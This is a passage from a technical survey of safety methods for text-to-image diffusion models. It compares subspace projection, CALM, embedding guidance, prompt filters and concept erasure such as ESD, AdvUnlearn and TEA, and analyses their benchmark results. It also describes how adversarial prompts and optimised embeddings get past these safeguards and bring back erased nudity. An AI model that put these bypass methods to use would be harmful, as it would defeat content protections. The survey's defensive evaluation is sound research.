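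The safety text is the same for every prompt, but its effect on the picture varies because the network makes a new noise prediction for each unfinished picture. SAFREE relies more directly on a fixed region of the text space.

### Subtracting an unsafe subspace

The basic operation is the projection from the deletion test in *No Safe Dose*, with e as the embedding and u as an unsafe direction of length 1:

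e′ = e − (e · u) u

To remove a subspace with several perpendicular directions, one subtracts the part of the vector along each. With u = (1, 0), a harmless term at (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8) and loses 0.6² = 36% of its squared length. A term farther from u, at (0.1, 0.995), loses only 1%. Rescaling both projected vectors to length 1 puts them at practically the same point, (0, 1), although their cosine similarity was 0.86 before projection. So projection damages harmless terms in proportion to how much they share with the unsafe ones, and it can erase differences between harmless terms.

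*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds the unsafe subspace from the embeddings of phrases the user chooses, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". It then edits only some of the prompt's token states. To choose which, it leaves out each word piece in turn, averages the others, and measures how far the average lies from the subspace. If leaving out "naked" moves the average further away, "naked" was bringing the prompt closer to the subspace. SAFREE flags a word piece when leaving it out gives a distance more than 1% above the mean of the distances for the other word pieces.

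The method projects the flagged token states out of the unsafe subspace, then projects them onto the space spanned by the prompt's averages to keep them close to the generator's usual inputs. The second projection can bring back some of what the first removed. Suppose the unsafe subspace is the first axis and the prompt's space is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The token state (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8) after the first projection and (0.38, 0.51) after the second, so nearly two-thirds of the unsafe component returns. A real prompt's space has many directions, and how much returns depends on their angles to the unsafe ones.

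Another formula limits how many denoising steps use the edited states, from about five when the projection hardly changes the prompt to seven when the result has nothing in common with the original. SAFREE also adjusts the picture's coarse features during those steps.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE lowered the attack success rate of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts from 83.1% to 11.4%, but that of MMA-Diffusion's prompts only from 95.7% to 58.5%. The ablation gives little evidence that the subspace itself accounts for the protection. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the flagged token states with blank ones instead of projecting them, the success rate on MMA-Diffusion was 51.2%, compared with 59.7% for projection alone. On another set of attacks, the two methods were almost equal (43.0% and 41.7%). Projection had a slightly better FID, at 36.5 against 37.6. Finding the right tokens seems to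 matter more for safety than how SAFREE edits them.

### Do unsafe categories share a subspace?

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, tested the assumption on the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each of the seven I2P categories (harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual, shocking and violence), they had a language model write 30 unsafe terms. They then fitted a subspace to the pooled embeddings of each list.

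They measured the overlap between two subspaces of k directions on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones average k/768, which is about 0.01 for eight directions. To test stability, they drew pairs of samples from the same category and checked whether the two samples in each pair gave the same subspace. They also compared subspaces from different categories. They used dog breeds, sorted into breed groups, as an example of categories that belong to one family.

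| Comparison | Unsafe | Mixed harmless | Dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same category, samples of 5 terms | 0.342 | 0.372 | |
| Same category, samples of 10 terms | 0.563 | 0.618 | |
| Same category, samples of 20 terms | 0.646 | 0.728 | |
| Different categories | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.076 |

The estimated subspace changes considerably with the choice of words. Park and colleagues describe each pair of samples as disjoint, but two samples of 20 from a list of 30 must share at least 10 terms, which by itself raises the measured overlap between their subspaces. Still, all the figures for a single category are far above chance. "Violence" has a recognisable structure in CLIP's space, about as stable as that of an ordinary harmless category.

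Different unsafe categories overlap only slightly more than unrelated harmless categories do, and much less than groups of dog breeds do. So unsafe categories do not group together in CLIP's space the way dog breeds do. People group violence, hate and nudity together because policies forbid them, but little in the captions would train the encoder to do the same.

However, this comparison cannot detect a shift shared by all unsafe categories, because Park and colleagues first centred the embeddings by subtracting each category's average. Suppose violent terms lie at (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0), sexual terms at (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2), and every harmless term has a first entry of 0. The first entry separates unsafe terms from harmless ones, but centring sets it to 0 for every term. The two unsafe categories then vary in perpendicular directions, so they have no overlap. The low overlap in the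 table shows that unsafe categories vary in different ways, but they could still all differ from harmless terms in the same direction.

Another test fitted a subspace to terms from six of the seven categories and measured what share of the embeddings' squared length it captured. The share was far lower for the seventh category than for the other six, and adding directions to the subspace did not close the gap. Some of the gap would appear with any list of words, because the subspace was fitted to the very terms used to score the six categories. A fairer comparison would also hold back some terms from each of the six. Still, the result gives developers reason to doubt that a list of terms about nudity and violence will also cover hate.

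### How many directions the word lists need

A subspace could cover all seven categories if it were large enough. To estimate the size, Park and colleagues used the effective rank, which counts directions according to how evenly the variation is spread over them:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of the variation along direction j. Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4. The unsafe categories had effective ranks of around 22, and all seven together had 187.

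The lengths of the lists explain much of these numbers. After centring, 30 terms can have an effective rank of at most 29, and 210 terms at most 209. A set of 210 random directions in 768 dimensions would have an effective rank of about 183. The reported 187 is higher, which would be strange for words with related meanings.

The figure of 187 also conflicts with the effective rank of 22 for single categories. Seven such categories can contribute at most 7 × 22 = 154, and the differences between their averages add at most 6, for a total of 160. Reaching 187 would require an effective rank of nearly 26 per category. Either the calculation differed from the published definition or one of the figures is wrong.

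The effective rank of 22, out of a possible 29, suggests that even one category's terms do not line up along a few directions. But *Keep It CALM* gives no effective rank for harmless lists, which might be just as scattered. Longer lists would be a better test. As the list grew, the effective rank would level off if unsafe meaning occupied a compact region, but keep rising if the meanings were scattered.

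### The cost to neighbouring subjects

A large subspace is a problem only if harmless meanings lie along the same directions. Park and colleagues therefore listed harmless terms on five subjects close to unsafe ones: combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery. They trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from general harmless ones such as "mountain" and "bread", then applied it to terms outside its training data.

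| Terms | Share classified as unsafe |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 94.5% |
| Harmless, on neighbouring subjects | 27.0% |
| Harmless, general | 3.4% |

The 94.5% result shows that unsafe terms share something the overlap test could not detect, since one set of weights recognises terms from all seven categories. But deleting the direction that separates them from safe terms would not necessarily make them safe. In the example above, removing the first entry turns (1, 2, 0) into (0, 2, 0), and the remaining 2 may still determine which violent act the generator draws. This is consistent with the deletion test in *No Safe Dose*, which did not reduce unsafe pictures.

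The 27.0% is harder to interpret. "Bleeding" is listed as both an unsafe self-harm term and a harmless medical one, and "skinning" also appears on both sides, so any classifier will get one copy of each wrong. Two terms among 150 explain little of the error rate, but the unsafe lists also include "autopsy", "combat" and "depression", which few policies would forbid outright. Part of the overlap between safe and unsafe terms therefore comes from judging words without context. Whole prompts give more context, though a pooled embedding may not preserve all of it.

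Park and colleagues then removed an unsafe subspace from every embedding and checked how many of each term's ten nearest neighbours remained. Unsafe terms changed most, as intended. Harmless terms on subjects close to the unsafe ones changed more than general terms, and the damage increased as the subspace grew. A small subspace alters fewer harmless prompts but leaves out much unsafe meaning, which they call a trade-off between coverage and selectivity.

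The same order appeared with a T5 text encoder and with the larger OpenCLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion XL uses, although T5's embeddings changed more overall. The trade-off is therefore not limited to one encoder or to contrastive training. However, all the measurements used pooled embeddings of words and short phrases, whereas SAFREE edits the token states of full prompts. They show why a fixed subspace is likely to cause problems, but not how often it spoils a picture.

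### Moving towards a harmless counterpart

CALM, the safeguard that Park and colleagues propose, pairs each unsafe term with a harmless one. "Nudity" goes with "portrait", "murder" with "mystery" and "shooting" with "photography". The difference between the two embeddings shows which way to move, and it leaves out much of what they have in common. CALM works in three stages:

1. It compares the prompt with every pair by subtracting its cosine with the harmless term from its cosine with the unsafe one. It combines the results for each category and selects up to three categories with positive scores. If there are none, it leaves the prompt alone.
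2. For each selected category, it averages the differences between the paired terms into a direction q. It then shifts any token state that lies on the unsafe side of a boundary just far enough to cross it.
3. During the first 30% of the denoising steps, it compares the noise predictions for the unsafe and harmless terms, and removes the part of the guidance that points towards the unsafe ones.

With one category, the shift in the second stage is

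h′ = h − (q · h + 0.05 ‖h‖) q

whenever the bracket is positive. If q is (1, 0), the token state (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.05, 0.8). CALM thus removes the whole component along q and a little more, so the edit itself is no gentler than a projection. Any gain in selectivity has to come from choosing better directions and from leaving unrelated prompts alone.

In Park and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, CALM reduced the success rate of MMA-Diffusion's prompts from 96.2% to 18.2%, while SAFREE reduced it to 60.3%. CALM barely changed FID on ordinary captions (24.7, compared with 24.5 without a safeguard).

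An ablation on small samples of 30 attack prompts shows which parts matter:

| Version | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| One pooled unsafe subspace, projected out | 45.6% |
| CALM without the change to token states | 28.9% |
| CALM without the change to the guidance | 10.0% |
| CALM with up to seven categories per prompt | 6.7% |
| Full CALM | 6.7% |

Most of the protection comes from changing the token states. Limiting the number of categories did not improve it, so the paired terms contribute more than the selection of categories. The choice of words was not critical either, since lists written by two other language models worked about as well as the original. Using only a quarter of the pairs also made no clear difference.

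Adapting a safeguard to each prompt can also make it less effective. Park and colleagues tested CASG, a method that picks a prompt's strongest unsafe category and applies an existing safeguard to that category alone. With Safe Latent Diffusion, CASG lowered the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's prompts from 64.6% to 48.1%, but with SAFREE it raised the rate from 27.8% to 72.2%. The strongest category may be the wrong one, and the narrow subspace for that category then misses the unsafe content.

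CALM also worked on newer generators, but less well on FLUX.1, where 43.0% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts still succeeded. SAFREE had almost no effect on FLUX.1: 72.2% of the prompts succeeded with it, compared with 73.4% without protection. One possible reason is that FLUX.1 keeps updating the edited token states during generation.

The evidence that CALM leaves harmless content alone is weaker than the evidence that it makes pictures safer. CALM preserved harmless embeddings better than a pooled subspace did, and the published pictures of neighbouring subjects look good. But the FID test used everyday captions, and Park and colleagues did not count how often CALM changes a medical or sporting picture. They also did not test prompts optimised against CALM by someone who knows its word pairs, and they acknowledge that such prompts would be harder to stop.

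### Using the unfinished picture to choose the direction

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoid a fixed direction altogether. At a denoising step, the generator can estimate what the finished picture will look like. A safety function g scores that estimate, and the method shifts the prompt's embedding c in the direction that raises the score fastest:

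c ← c + ρ ∇g

Here ∇g is the gradient with respect to c, and ρ sets the size of the shift. Because the direction depends on the prompt and the current picture, the method does not require unsafe prompts to share a subspace, but it does require a good safety function. For nudity, Na and colleagues used NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. For violence, they used the CLIP similarity between the picture and a text about violence, with the sign reversed. Using CLIP similarity this way brings back the problems of concept vectors, including the risk of improving the score without making the picture safer.

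The researchers shifted the embedding because shifting the picture itself depends more on the exact shape of the safety function. In a two-dimensional example, they distorted the function but kept its ranking of safe and unsafe points. Shifting the points directly then moved them too far from the correct distribution, while shifting the condition was more accurate.

At the strongest settings, the share of safe pictures on violent prompts rose from 11% to 70% for FLUX and from 4% to 77% for Stable Diffusion XL, while CLIP scores on ordinary captions fell slightly. The extra computation is considerable, and memory use for Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes, or to 23 with less precise arithmetic.

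*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) instead shifts the picture away from user-defined concept vectors, but only while the estimated picture's similarity to a concept exceeds a threshold. With several concepts, using only the most similar one gave better results than averaging them all. This is some further evidence against combining different kinds of unsafe content into one signal.

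Comparisons of these methods vary greatly between papers. The table shows the percentage of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts that still produced nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, as measured by three teams. Ranges cover different settings of the same method.

| Safeguard | Yoon and colleagues | Na and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.1 | 92 | 79.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 57.0–64.6 | 24 | 64.6 |
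| SAFREE | 11.4 | 64 | 27.8 |
| Safe text embedding guidance | | 8–21 | 45.6 |
| CALM | | | 7.6 |

In every column, the team's own method does best. Na and colleagues rank Safe Latent Diffusion well ahead of SAFREE, while the other two teams find the opposite. Differences in the prompts, the sampler, the strength of each safeguard and how each team counts nudity could all contribute to this disagreement. An attack success rate from one paper is therefore a poor basis for choosing between these methods.

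### Prompt filters that reshape the embeddings

A filter that blocks prompts only has to find a boundary between safe and unsafe ones, which the linear classifier's results suggest is easier than removing unsafe meaning. It can also learn a new space in which that boundary is clearer. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) adds a small trained layer to the frozen text encoder. The layer uses cross-attention, with queries from a forbidden concept and keys and values from the prompt's token states. For the concept "murder", it can learn to give "murdered" a high weight in "a man gets murdered" and to ignore "a man". The filter blocks the prompt if the resulting embedding is close enough to that of any forbidden concept.

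The training is contrastive, like CLIP's, but uses different pairs. A language model wrote unsafe prompts around each concept and then a harmless version of each prompt, such as "a man gets kissed". Training moves the concept's embedding towards the unsafe prompt and away from the harmless version and the other prompts in the batch. Liu and colleagues kept 145 of the dataset's 723 concepts out of training to test the filter on new ones. A developer can add a concept to the list without retraining, as with an ordinary concept vector. However, the harmless versions do not mention the concept, so training on these pairs alone does not teach the filter to allow harmless prompts that do, such as "a surgeon stops the bleeding".

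*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with both harmful and harmless examples. A small network first reshapes the prompt's CLIP embedding. The system then finds the nearest stored examples of each kind, and a second network uses their similarities to the prompt to decide whether it is unsafe. This helps with prompts such as "a man licking a woman's hair", whose single nearest match is sexually explicit because of the word "licking". If the system judges a prompt unsafe, it still generates the picture but blurs the regions that most resemble the harmful examples.

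The system worked best with eleven neighbours. Zhang and colleagues relate this to how many dimensions unsafe meaning has, but the best number also depends on how many examples the system stores and how similar they are, so it does not independently measure the region's size.

The full system removed 92.8% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet had found in the unprotected pictures, compared with 83.2% when it used CLIP's original embeddings instead of the reshaped ones. The same paper elsewhere reports 99.5% for what appears to be the same system and prompt set, so the gap between 83.2% and 92.8% is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

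The tests of the decision threshold used only adversarial prompts, and the system flagged between 91% and 99% of them. A filter that flagged every prompt would score 100% on that test. Testing whether reshaped embeddings reduce the false alarms on surgery or boxing would require harmless prompts about those subjects.

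## Removing a concept from the text encoder or from the generator

Concept erasure changes the model's weights once, before release, whereas SAFREE and similar safeguards edit the prompt's embedding for every request. Developers can edit the weights of the denoising network or the text encoder. In several published tests, edits to the encoder have resisted adversarial prompts better than edits to the denoising network, but they don't reduce the generator's ability to draw the concept.

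### ESD: training the generator to steer away

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which needs the concept's name but no pictures. A frozen copy of the original denoising network acts as the teacher. Each training step has three parts:

1. The network in training produces a partly denoised picture from the concept's name.
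2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt.
3. The network in training learns to predict a combination of the two whenever it receives the name:

target = unprompted − η × (prompted − unprompted)

This is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, and η sets the strength. In the earlier example, where an entry was 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the target at η = 1 is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the unprompted prediction stays at 0.2, ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, compared with 2.45 from the original network. Asking for the concept therefore pushes the picture away from it. The edited network should produce a picture x with probability proportional to P(x) / P(c | x)^η, so pictures in which the concept c is easy to recognize become rare.

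ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and ESD-u trains the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it mainly from pictures whose prompts named him, while ESD-u also removed parts of it from pictures in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, because a prompt can lead to a nude picture without mentioning nudity.

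ESD leaves no separate filter to switch off, and "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models", the paper that introduced it, states that nobody can circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights. Later tests, however, brought erased concepts back in several ways.

### SafeCLIP: moving unsafe captions onto safe ones

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2024) retrained both of CLIP's encoders on 165,000 sets of four items: a safe caption, a safe picture, and an unsafe version of each. A language model wrote the unsafe captions by altering the safe ones, across 20 categories that include hate, violence, theft and nudity. For example, it changed "An airplane flying in a clear blue sky" to a caption in which the plane crashes into a building.

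The training combines four losses. Two of them train the embeddings of unsafe captions and pictures to match the original CLIP embeddings of both the corresponding safe caption and the safe picture. The other two keep the embeddings of safe captions and pictures close to the originals, because a generator trained with the old encoder could not otherwise use the new one.

With SafeCLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of pictures that two classifiers judged unsafe fell from 26.2% to 3.6% on test captions produced in the same way as the training captions. On I2P, the prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, it fell only from 35.7% to 22.2%. SafeCLIP seems to have learned the language model's way of writing unsafe captions better than unsafe requests in general. The losses may also be part of the problem. They compare embeddings in the shared space, so they train the pooled embedding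 directly, while Stable Diffusion uses the token states. (*No Safe Dose*, which trained generators with SafeCLIP from the start, found about a third fewer unsafe pictures than with CLIP.)

### AdvUnlearn: training against adversarial prompts

ESD trains on the concept's name, but an attacker will use a different input. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces AdvUnlearn, which alternates between finding an input that still makes the model generate the concept and applying ESD's loss to that input.

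On its own, this made ordinary pictures much worse. The team added a penalty for changing the predictions on 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of" some object:

loss = ESD loss on the adversarial input + γ × average of ‖new prediction − original prediction‖²

The weight γ was 0.3 for nudity. The team then compared edits to the denoising network with edits to the text encoder. The attack in this test adapts to each model and has access to that model's weights.

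| Method | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | denoising network | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| Adversarial training without the penalty | denoising network | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | denoising network | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

ESD's loss applied to the encoder gave the lowest attack success rate, but it also ruined ordinary pictures (FID 59.1), and attacks rarely succeed on a model that can draw very little. The two AdvUnlearn rows make a fairer comparison because their FIDs are almost equal. There, attacks succeeded a third as often against the encoder edit as against the generator edit. One plausible reason is that every wording of a request has to pass through the encoder, while the concept can enter the picture through many layers of the denoising network.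 However, the encoder edit lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 0.311 to 0.290.

AdvUnlearn did better on other concepts. The same attack succeeded 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches. An attack that works on embeddings instead of words was harder to stop. It succeeded 39% of the time for nudity and 24–48% for Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object.

The edited encoder also works in related generators without further training, but it becomes less effective the more they differ from the original. It lowered the attack success rate from 96% to 16% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 83% to 43% in Protogen, and from 90% to 61% in DreamShaper.

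Training only the first few encoder layers gave too little protection against nudity. Causal tracing had shown that repairing the first layer was enough to restore a concept, but that result came from ordinary prompts. For objects and styles, training the first layer alone was enough even under attack.

### HiRM: an early edit with a late target

Basu and colleagues' erasure method rewrites part of the text encoder's first block. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) found that this method reduced nudity on a set of I2P prompts from 24.8% to 7.1%. It also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 0.310 to 0.273. When they instead pushed the first block's output for nudity towards random directions, nudity fell to 0.75%, but the CLIP score fell to 0.187. They suggest that the first block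 produces components that many concepts share, so distorting its output harms all of them.

Their method, HiRM, still changes only the first block's weights but applies the loss to the last block's output. For a prompt that contains the concept, it minimises

(1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − c r̂ₜ‖²

where hₜ is the final token state at position t, T the number of positions, r̂ₜ a random direction of length 1, and c a scale. A second version, HiRM-S, replaces the random directions with meaningful targets. "Van Gogh" moves towards "painting", and a prompt about nudity moves towards its own token states minus a nudity direction. Neither version trains on harmless prompts, so limiting the edit to one block is the main protection for other concepts.

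HiRM-S lowered the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, the adaptive attack in the AdvUnlearn table, from 78.2% to 19.0%, and lowered the success rate of MMA-Diffusion's prompts from 67.9% to 3.3%. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 0.315 to 0.306. HiRM thus reached about the same robustness as AdvUnlearn with a smaller drop in CLIP score, although the tests used different prompts and the study did not compare the two methods directly.

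### TEA: making two kinds of prompt indistinguishable

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder on pairs of prompts with and without the concept. A language model wrote 50 prompts about nudity and five harmless versions, or "anchors", of each. For instance, "woman without clothes near window" is paired with "woman standing by the window in a long dress".

A small network, the discriminator, takes one token state at a time and predicts whether it came from a concept prompt or an anchor. The encoder learns to make the discriminator predict wrongly. A second loss keeps the anchors' token states close to the original encoder's. Training on the 250 pairs takes about five seconds on one graphics card, compared with roughly 15 hours for AdvUnlearn.

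The method is based on an inequality from domain adaptation theory, which studies how well a model trained on one kind of data works on another. Let z be the encoder's output for a prompt, and let h(z) be the probability that the frozen generator draws the concept when given z. The risk R on a group of prompts is the average of h(z) over the group.

Now pick a threshold t between 0 and 1 and flag every output for which h(z) is above t. This flagging rule is a classifier. Farashah and colleagues define the divergence d between two groups by the classifier that treats them most differently:

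d = 2 × max |share flagged among concept prompts − share flagged among concept-free prompts|

The maximum covers every classifier in some permitted class. If that class includes the flagging rule for every t, then for each t the share of concept prompts above t can exceed the share of concept-free prompts above t by at most d/2. The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the share of cases above t, added up (integrated) over all t from 0 to 1. Adding up the differences in the same way gives the bound:

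R(concept prompts) ≤ R(concept-free prompts) + d/2

Suppose concept-free prompts lead to nudity 1% of the time, and no permitted classifier flags the two groups at rates more than 4 percentage points apart. Then d/2 is 0.04, so concept prompts lead to nudity at most 5% of the time. The loss on the anchors is meant to keep the first term small, and fooling the discriminator is meant to shrink the second.

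### Why a low measured divergence is not a guarantee

The bound requires that the generator stay frozen, that its random noise not depend on the prompt, and that the permitted classifiers include those based on h, which may be as complicated as the generator itself. Farashah and colleagues estimated the divergence with a linear classifier on averaged token states. After training, the classifier's error was higher at every layer, so the two groups had become harder to separate, but a linear classifier can miss differences that affect the generator's output.

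Suppose the concept prompts end up at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The best straight line for separating the two groups misclassifies one point in four. The standard estimate of the divergence, 2 × (1 − 2 × error), is then 1, so the risk on concept prompts would seem to exceed the risk on harmless prompts by at most 0.5. But the product of the two entries is 1 for both concept prompts and −1 for both harmless ones, so a generator that responds to this product could draw nudity for every concept prompt and for none of the others. The true divergence is 2, so the bound places no limit on the risk.

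TEA's discriminator has a similar weakness because it evaluates each token state separately, while the generator uses the whole sequence. Two groups of prompts can have matching individual states that combine differently, just as two sentences can contain the same words in a different order.

The bound also applies only to the average risk over one distribution of prompts. A prompt that always produces nudity adds only 0.1 percentage points to that average if it makes up one in a thousand prompts, but an attacker can send it every time. The bound does not cover kinds of prompts that are absent from the distribution.

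Farashah and colleagues also prove that their training game has an equilibrium at which the two groups' representations coincide. The proof assumes that the encoder and the discriminator are flexible enough to reach any solution, and it does not show that five seconds of training is enough to reach the equilibrium. The theory explains why alignment should help, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

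### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Farashah and colleagues compared the methods on fixed lists of adversarial prompts from three earlier attacks (MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D). They used the NudeNet detector to determine which pictures counted as successes, and they calculated FID and CLIP score using 5,000 everyday captions. They report no FID for the unmodified model, presumably because its pictures are the reference set, so their FID values are not comparable with those in the AdvUnlearn paper.

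| Method | Part edited | Average attack success | FID | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 92.6% | | 31.45 |
| SafeCLIP | text encoder | 56.0% | 10.3 | 31.10 |
| ESD | denoising network | 32.6% | 12.0 | 30.55 |
| GLoCE | denoising network | 3.1% | 14.0 | 30.16 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 1.4% | 14.4 | 29.17 |
| TEA | text encoder | 1.1% | 14.0 | 30.72 |

The difference in attack success between TEA and AdvUnlearn is too small to matter, and AdvUnlearn did better on the P4D prompts (1.1% against 2.2%). TEA's advantages are its higher CLIP score and much shorter training. SafeCLIP did worse than ESD, so editing the encoder does not guarantee robustness. GLoCE, which adds small modules to the denoising network and activates them when the concept appears, came close to the best encoder edits.

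GLoCE looks weaker against attacks that adapt to the model. In models with ten celebrities erased, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered them in 38% of attempts with GLoCE, 92% with ESD, 6% with AdvUnlearn and 4% with TEA. Each method was tested on only 50 pictures, so AdvUnlearn and TEA differ by a single picture.

The kind of attack also explains why AdvUnlearn's rate is 1.4% in the table but 21.1% in its own team's test. The table uses fixed lists of prompts that predate the edited model, while the team used UnlearnDiffAtk, which adapts its prompts to that model. ESD's rate varies even on the same Ring-A-Bell prompts, from 26% in Farashah and colleagues' test to as much as 79% in Lee and colleagues'. Lee and colleagues probably used a milder version of ESD, since theirs barely changed ordinary pictures.

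TEA aligns all the prompt's token states except the padding. Aligning only the states of the words that name the concept raised the success rate of MMA-Diffusion's prompts from 1.2% to 28.3%. This agrees with the experiments on "a man without glasses", where deleting one word's state left the concept in the others.

### Generators with language-model encoders

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, Farashah and colleagues used TEA to train both CLIP encoders and T5, each with its own discriminator. Average attack success fell from 42.8% to 7.5%, so TEA also works on T5, which was trained without pictures. The CLIP score fell from 32.25 to 31.13, and the FID was 11.0. DES, the closest competing method, also edits the text encoder. It damaged ordinary pictures somewhat less (CLIP score 32.12, FID 8.9) but left attack success at 24.9%.

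The team then put two of the edited encoders into FLUX.1 without any further training. Attack success fell from 66.2% to 24.5%.

Lee and colleagues replaced FLUX.1's CLIP encoder, which supplies a single pooled embedding, and left its T5 encoder unchanged. On one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, attack success fell from 88.4% to 37.9%. The pooled embedding evidently has a strong influence on whether FLUX.1 draws nudity, although T5's token states can still carry the request.

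Edits to the encoder and the generator can reinforce each other. On the same prompts, attacks on FLUX.1 succeeded 41.1% of the time with ESD alone and 12.6% with ESD and HiRM's encoder. For EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for FLUX.1, adding HiRM's encoder lowered the rate from 29.5% to 3.2%. CLIP scores on ordinary captions hardly changed. Developers have good reason to use both edits, since adversarial prompts that get past one often fail against the other.

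All these generators use T5. The results may not carry over to Qwen-Image and other generators whose text encoder is a large vision-language model.

### What the measurements miss

NudeNet overstated how much nudity remained in FLUX.1's images. Farashah and colleagues looked at images it had counted as successful attacks and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. They then classified the same images with LlavaGuard, which considers the whole picture. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

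| Prompts | Unmodified, NudeNet | Unmodified, LlavaGuard | TEA, NudeNet | TEA, LlavaGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.9 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 0.3 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 16.5 |
| P4D | 58.7 | 20.7 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

TEA helps according to both classifiers, but they differ widely on how often the model produces unsafe images. On MMA-Diffusion's prompts, one flags almost six times as many images from the unmodified FLUX.1 as the other. LlavaGuard also makes mistakes, so the true figures could lie between the two. The choice of evaluator can also change how methods rank. Lee and colleagues report that HiRM and a method called RECE scored about equally well under NudeNet, while a multimodal language model rated HiRM higher.

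When erasure is measured with a detector, a picture with nothing recognisable in it can also count as a success. After ESD erased celebrities, only 66–74% of the pictures that should have shown them had a detectable face, compared with at least 96.8% for TEA. Part of ESD's apparent success therefore came from pictures without a detectable face.

Success at removing nudity is weak evidence that a method can remove hate or humiliation, because nudity has a more recognisable look. Of the four encoder methods, only SafeCLIP was designed to cover such categories together. On I2P, it lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 41.4% to 23.6% for hate, from 43.7% to 26.7% for violence and from 24.8% to 15.9% for sexual content. The proportional reductions are similar, but more than half of the unsafe outputs remained in each category.

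#### CLIP score as a test of erasure

Studies of erasure use the CLIP score to check both that ordinary pictures still match their captions and that the erased concept is gone. The score has weaknesses in both uses.

CLIP score, when used to check ordinary pictures, shares CLIP's difficulty matching attributes to objects, so it might hardly drop if an edited encoder caused the generator to put colours on the wrong objects. The everyday captions in these tests are also unlikely to describe many scenes of swimming, breastfeeding or surgery, where erasing nudity would probably do the most harm.

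Checking whether a concept has gone by its CLIP score can rank removal methods in the wrong order. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) measured both the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the concept's name and the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to be worse at predicting the concept's pictures, had a CLIP score of 24.3, and the classifier recognised the concept in 0.6% of pictures. ESD-x had a lower CLIP score, 21.1, but the classifier recognised the concept more often, in 3.6% of pictures. Gradient ascent tends to replace a concept with something close to it, which would explain a high CLIP score even when the concept is absent.

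### Removing knowledge or blocking the prompt

SafeCLIP, AdvUnlearn, HiRM and TEA do not change the denoising network, so it keeps whatever it learned about drawing nudity. An encoder edit therefore protects only while people use the generator with the edited encoder. A developer can ensure this by keeping the model on its own servers, but not after publishing the generator's weights.

For edits to the generator, whether the knowledge is gone is less obvious. Lu and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms. In avoidance, the network learns to steer away from the concept when the prompt asks for it but could still draw it. In removal, the network loses the ability to draw it. They erased ten kinds of object and three art styles, one at a time, and tried to bring each one back. These are some of their results, as the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept:

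| Test | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent | STEREO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt that names the concept | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Embedding optimised to recover it | 65.9 | 31.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Original network draws the first 10 of 50 steps | 54.8 | 36.9 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Extra random noise during generation | 30.7 | 27.7 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Unrelated concepts, requested by name | 71.3 | 70.4 | 52.2 | 52.8 |

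ESD suppresses the concept almost perfectly on ordinary prompts, but in every other test the concept returned in more than a quarter of pictures. This is consistent with the model avoiding the concept rather than losing it. Gradient ascent comes closest to removing the concept, but it was also the worst at drawing unrelated ones. STEREO, a generator-side method that trains against adversarial prompts, was robust to optimised embeddings but not to having the original network begin the picture.

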